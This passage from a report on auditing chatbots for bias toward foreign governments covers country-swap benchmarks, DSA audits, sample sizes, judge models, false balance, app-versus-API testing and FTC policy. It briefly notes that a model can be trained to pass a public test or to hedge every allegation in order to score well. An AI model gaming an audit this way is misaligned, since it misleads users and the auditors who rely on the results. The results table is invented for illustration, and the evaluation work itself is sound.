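The graded wordings are worth copying. For the flood barrier, they could run from "How much did that thief take?" to "Why are traitors smearing the minister?" The auditor would have to replace OpenAI's topics, which came from US party platforms and cultural disputes, and add web search, which OpenAI left out. OpenAI reports early signs that the same five faults appear in other regions, but misstating legal status isn't one of them.

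### Swapping countries in Poli-Bias

Poli-Bias is closer to what an audit of allegations needs. It swaps which of two countries is the aggressor and which is the target, keeps the other facts the same, and asks the model to classify the act under international law, rate its severity or defend one side. Abboud and colleagues used 61 scenario templates and 32 pairs of countries. Half of the pairs were in recent armed conflict or political tension. The other half were controls, which were invented or had no notable recent conflict. A judge scored from 0 to 15 how much the two responses differed in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility.

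All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller Qwen3.5 model.

Models rarely answer exactly the same way twice, and an auditor could easily mistake that inconsistency for bias. The researchers therefore also measured how much the answers changed when they reworded the opening sentence but kept the countries the same. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this baseline for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for the controls.

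In 22.3% of the pairs of countries in conflict or tension, the smaller Qwen3.5 model refused the scenario for only one country, which raised its score. The larger GPT-OSS model had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused the scenario for both countries.

Poli-Bias covers crimes between states rather than officials accused of theft, and it tests only single prompts in English. Its scores measure how much two answers differ, so two summaries that both left out the invoices could look perfectly even-handed. An auditor testing summaries of allegations therefore also has to check them against the list of facts.

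### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and civic discourse, and pay for an independent audit every year. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, explain that the act defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, so it is hard to apply to text that a chatbot generates. It is easier to apply to a chatbot inside a very large search engine, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

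The compulsory audits check whether a company meets its duties under the act, which don't include treating foreign governments equally. Outside researchers have come closer to testing for equal treatment. Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages on the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, using a Dutch internet address where they could. They swapped terms such as "EU election" and "US election" to see which ones triggered a block, and found major inconsistencies between languages.

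The audit looked for answers that a separate layer of software had blocked, such as Copilot's "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." This method can't detect an answer that discusses the flood barrier but omits the invoices. An audit of allegations could also test the public versions of the chatbots and compare languages, but it would need to score each answer on the facts it includes and cover users outside the EU.

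### How many prompts an audit needs

An audit with too few prompts can miss a real difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates in two groups, the number of independent prompts needed per group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). For refusal rates of 14% and 34%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3448 / 0.04, or 68. A slightly more cautious version gives 71, so about 70 prompts per group are enough. Detecting the smaller gap between 10% and 15% requires many more prompts. The two versions give 682 and 686, so the auditor should plan for about 690 per group.

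Using the same dossiers for both groups reduces the number needed. Suppose a chatbot refuses both versions of 12% of the dossiers, only the restrictive version of 22%, and only the permissive version of 2%. The overall refusal rates are again 34% and 14%, but about 45 dossiers are enough because the two versions of each dossier are compared directly.

Sending the same prompt several times adds little information. If five answers to one prompt correlate at 0.8, they provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent answers. Even unlimited repeats would provide only as much as 1.25. To match 70 independent prompts, an auditor who repeats everything five times needs 59 dossiers and 295 requests. Writing 11 more dossiers and sending each prompt once takes only 70 requests. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much the chatbot's answers to the same prompt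 vary.

Testing seven scores across five features gives 35 comparisons. At the 5% level, nearly two of them would show a difference by chance even if the chatbot were even-handed. The auditor should therefore name the main comparison before starting.

### Why the number of countries matters

These calculations are enough for a claim about the countries in the audit. A provider that only wants to know whether its chatbot treats ministers in Thailand and Chile alike needs to test only those two countries. A claim about restrictive jurisdictions in general requires testing more of those jurisdictions, because another thousand prompts about Thailand would not show how the chatbot treats ministers in Vietnam.

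Suppose that refusal rates within each group of countries have a standard deviation of s, and that the auditor sends m independent prompts about each of k countries per group. The variance of the estimated gap is then:

2s²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(km)

The first term doesn't contain m, so extra prompts can't reduce it. With s at 15 percentage points and refusal rates of 14% and 34%, the margins of error are:

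| Countries per group | Prompts per country | Prompts per group | 95% margin of error for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | ±26 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | ±15 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±11 points |

With five countries per group, even 5,000 prompts per group leave a margin of error wider than the 20-point gap. Spreading 100 prompts over 20 countries works better. The Oversight Board had five countries per group, which is probably one reason its confidence interval was so wide.

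As well as including more countries, the auditor should choose restrictive and permissive jurisdictions that are as similar as possible in wealth and in the amount of independent reporting about them.

### Judges that share the bias

Thousands of answers are too many for people to grade, but a model used to grade them may have learned the same slant as the chatbot. If both learned from official news to describe a three-week inquiry as "thorough", the grading model won't mark the word as slanted.

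Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. When Anthropic checked its test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Models trained on much the same text may agree because they make the same mistakes. They can also apply the same rule differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

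Abboud and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, more thoroughly. GLM-4.7, a judge from a Chinese developer, found more bias in every model than Claude did but ranked the models almost identically. Hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores. Two people graded 50 pairs. Their agreement with each other was 0.75 and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of those pairs were deliberately difficult, and on a random half the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

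A list of facts probably helps more than a second judge, because "Does the answer mention the invoices?" leaves less room for slant than "Is the answer fair?" The auditor can also test the judge with planted errors, for example by deleting the invoices from some good summaries and changing "closed" to "cleared" in others. If the judge catches 95% of omissions for one country and 70% for another, a chatbot that leaves out the main evidence in 30% of its answers about each country will appear to do so in 28.5% and 21%, a gap created entirely by the judge.

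Humans still need to grade valence, at least for a sample. To compare languages, they can work from translations that hide the original language, as in the comparison by Waight and colleagues. Translation may remove some loaded words, so a native speaker should check the originals as well.

### Scores that reward false balance

A provider that trains its chatbot to do well on an audit may make the chatbot's answers worse. Anthropic's test measures the share of responses that acknowledge opposing views, with phrases such as "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% and Llama 4 in 31%. For an argument about tax policy, a higher figure may well be better. But if a fair court has convicted a minister on strong evidence, adding "although supporters call the case political" to every summary would raise the score and mislead the user.

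The versions of each dossier with different evidence test whether a chatbot hedges every allegation equally. Graders compare the answer based on a rumour with the answer based on a conviction, without knowing which is which, and record which describes the stronger case, if either does. The chatbot passes if they choose the answer based on the conviction. A chatbot that hedges everything equally will fail, even if it treats all countries the same.

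### Testing the version people use

Researchers usually send their prompts through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build products on a model. The API is fast and easy to automate, but the consumer app may add standing instructions, search and filters, which can change responses substantially. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on claude.ai, with its standing instructions.

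A chatbot's app and API may even use different models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them, while the API returned a refusal. An auditor who used only the API could have recorded refusals that app users never saw.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received a new GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July model under the same name. OpenAI announced that change, but auditors can't count on every update being announced. If an auditor tests Chile on Monday and Thailand on Thursday, they could mistake the effect of an unannounced update on Wednesday for a difference in how the chatbot treats the two countries.

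Sending the requests in random order spreads the effect of a chatbot update over all the countries. The auditor should also repeat a few fixed questions every day, and look for an update if the answers suddenly change. The auditor should record the date, account type and app version with each result. Where a provider's terms forbid automated use of its app, people can enter a smaller set of dossiers by hand and compare the results with the API's. If the two disagree, the app's results show what users get.

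### Who writes the reference answer

OpenAI wrote reference responses for its test to illustrate the standards in its Model Spec, and even these did not get a perfect score. The test is a sensible way to find out whether ChatGPT meets OpenAI's standards, but it can't show whether those standards are right.

Even when a dossier sets out the available evidence, somebody has to decide which facts are material. A supporter of the minister might leave out the invoices, while a critic might add the country's corruption ranking. A panel from several countries, including people sympathetic to the governments concerned, could list the material facts and publish the list before the test. If the panel can't agree on whether a fact is material, the auditor can report the results with and without it.

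An experiment with readers can inform the panel's decision. One group reads a summary that includes the fact, and another reads the same summary without it. If the two groups reach clearly different estimates of whether the minister stole the money, the fact matters to readers. The panel still has to judge whether the fact is relevant, since a corruption ranking could sway readers too.

A list is also better than a model answer because two good summaries can use quite different words.

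### Who should audit

Providers can test every layer of a chatbot before anyone uses it, but they also choose the test and decide what to publish. Anthropic reduced this problem by releasing its prompts so that others could check its results. It also published scores that put two competitors slightly ahead of its own models. However, developers can train a model to pass a public test.

Outside researchers can keep their dossiers secret and replace them after each round, but they usually can't see a model's standing instructions or filters and may not know the country well. People who have reported from the country, or fled it, can spot a slanted word that a foreign researcher would miss, but they may have their own grievances against the government. An auditor who takes money from a government covered in the dossiers has a conflict of interest.

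Providers could test every release, while an independent group tests the consumer app with secret dossiers. Governments can help by requiring providers to give auditors access and publish the results. Auditors should use test accounts, not real users' conversations. No government should write the reference answers, especially those about itself.

### When a government enforces neutrality

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for public comment until 31 July. The FTC (2026) argued in its announcement that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. According to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the proposal emphasizes telling consumers about such steering and doesn't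 prohibit it outright.

Part of the FTC's proposal is reasonable. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects to other parts but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it unexpected objectives. If a provider promised to disclose omissions and then secretly removed the flood-barrier invoices, a regulator could prove the deception without deciding whether the minister stole anything.

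The danger begins when the regulator has to decide which answer is accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal partly for this reason. The advocacy groups argue that post-training always involves human choices, so there is no unaltered model to compare a "steered" one with. They imagine an agency requiring a disclaimer from any newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideology before accuracy, which most Americans would recognize as censorship.

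The groups also point out that the proposal's examples come from one side of American politics. These examples include a developer who corrects supposed "historical injustices" and a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. The groups warn that a later commission with other views could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

The proposal's origin supports their concern. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to an executive order that directed the FTC to address state laws requiring changes to AI outputs. The FTC accuses Colorado of using its AI law to push companies toward the state's ideological objectives. Two governments can therefore each see their own rule as a defence against bias.

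Americans can attack such a policy in public and challenge it in court. In the flood-barrier country, a ministry with the same power could declare the closed file accurate and order chatbots to treat the invoices as misinformation. An editor who objected could face another charge. Rules about procedure are harder to abuse this way. For example, a law could require providers to publish their refusal and omission rates by country without specifying what any answer should contain.

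### Reading a table of results

All the figures below are invented and describe two imaginary chatbots, A and B. Each answered 20 dossiers for each of 20 countries in every group, in English, through its consumer app and from abroad. Every dossier had seven material facts. Every row after the first excludes refusals.

| Measure (invented figures) | A, real permissive | A, real restrictive | A, invented permissive | A, invented restrictive | B, every group |
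| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 4% | 19% | 4% | 5% | 45% |
| Material facts included | 91% | 78% | 91% | 90% | 60% |
| Correct status | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Correct attribution | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Denial in a neutral verb | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Average valence | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Omissions with a notice | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
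| Stronger case described when evidence is stronger | 92% | 74% | 92% | 91% | 15% |

Chatbot B treats every group identically but is still the worse of the two, because it refuses almost half of the requests and its answers hardly change whether an allegation is only a rumour or has led to a conviction.

Chatbot A refuses 15 points more often for real restrictive jurisdictions than for real permissive ones, but the gap between the invented groups is only one point, so it is probably reacting to particular countries rather than to the speech laws in the dossiers. The auditor should calculate a margin of error from the refusal rates of the individual countries. If it is close to the 11 points in the earlier example, chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. The individual rates also matter because an average of 19% could come from two countries at 90% and eighteen at about 11%, in which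 case "A refuses more for restrictive jurisdictions" would be a poor description of the result.

The seemingly modest fall in material facts from 91% to 78% could mean that A included six of the seven facts as often as before and never mentioned the seventh. If the seventh were the main evidence, as the invoices are for the flood barrier, users would be missing the fact they most needed. A's favourable valence and its weaker response to strong evidence are two more reasons to suspect that it omits the main evidence. The auditor should therefore publish a separate rate for each fact.

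Almost none of A's omissions come with a notice. That is unsurprising if they result from ordinary carelessness, but if a legal restriction caused them, the provider should have told its users. To look for the cause, the auditor can send the same dossiers through the API, provided it runs the same version of the model. If the missing evidence appears in the API's summaries, the app's standing instructions or filters probably removed it. Otherwise, the model's training is the more likely cause.
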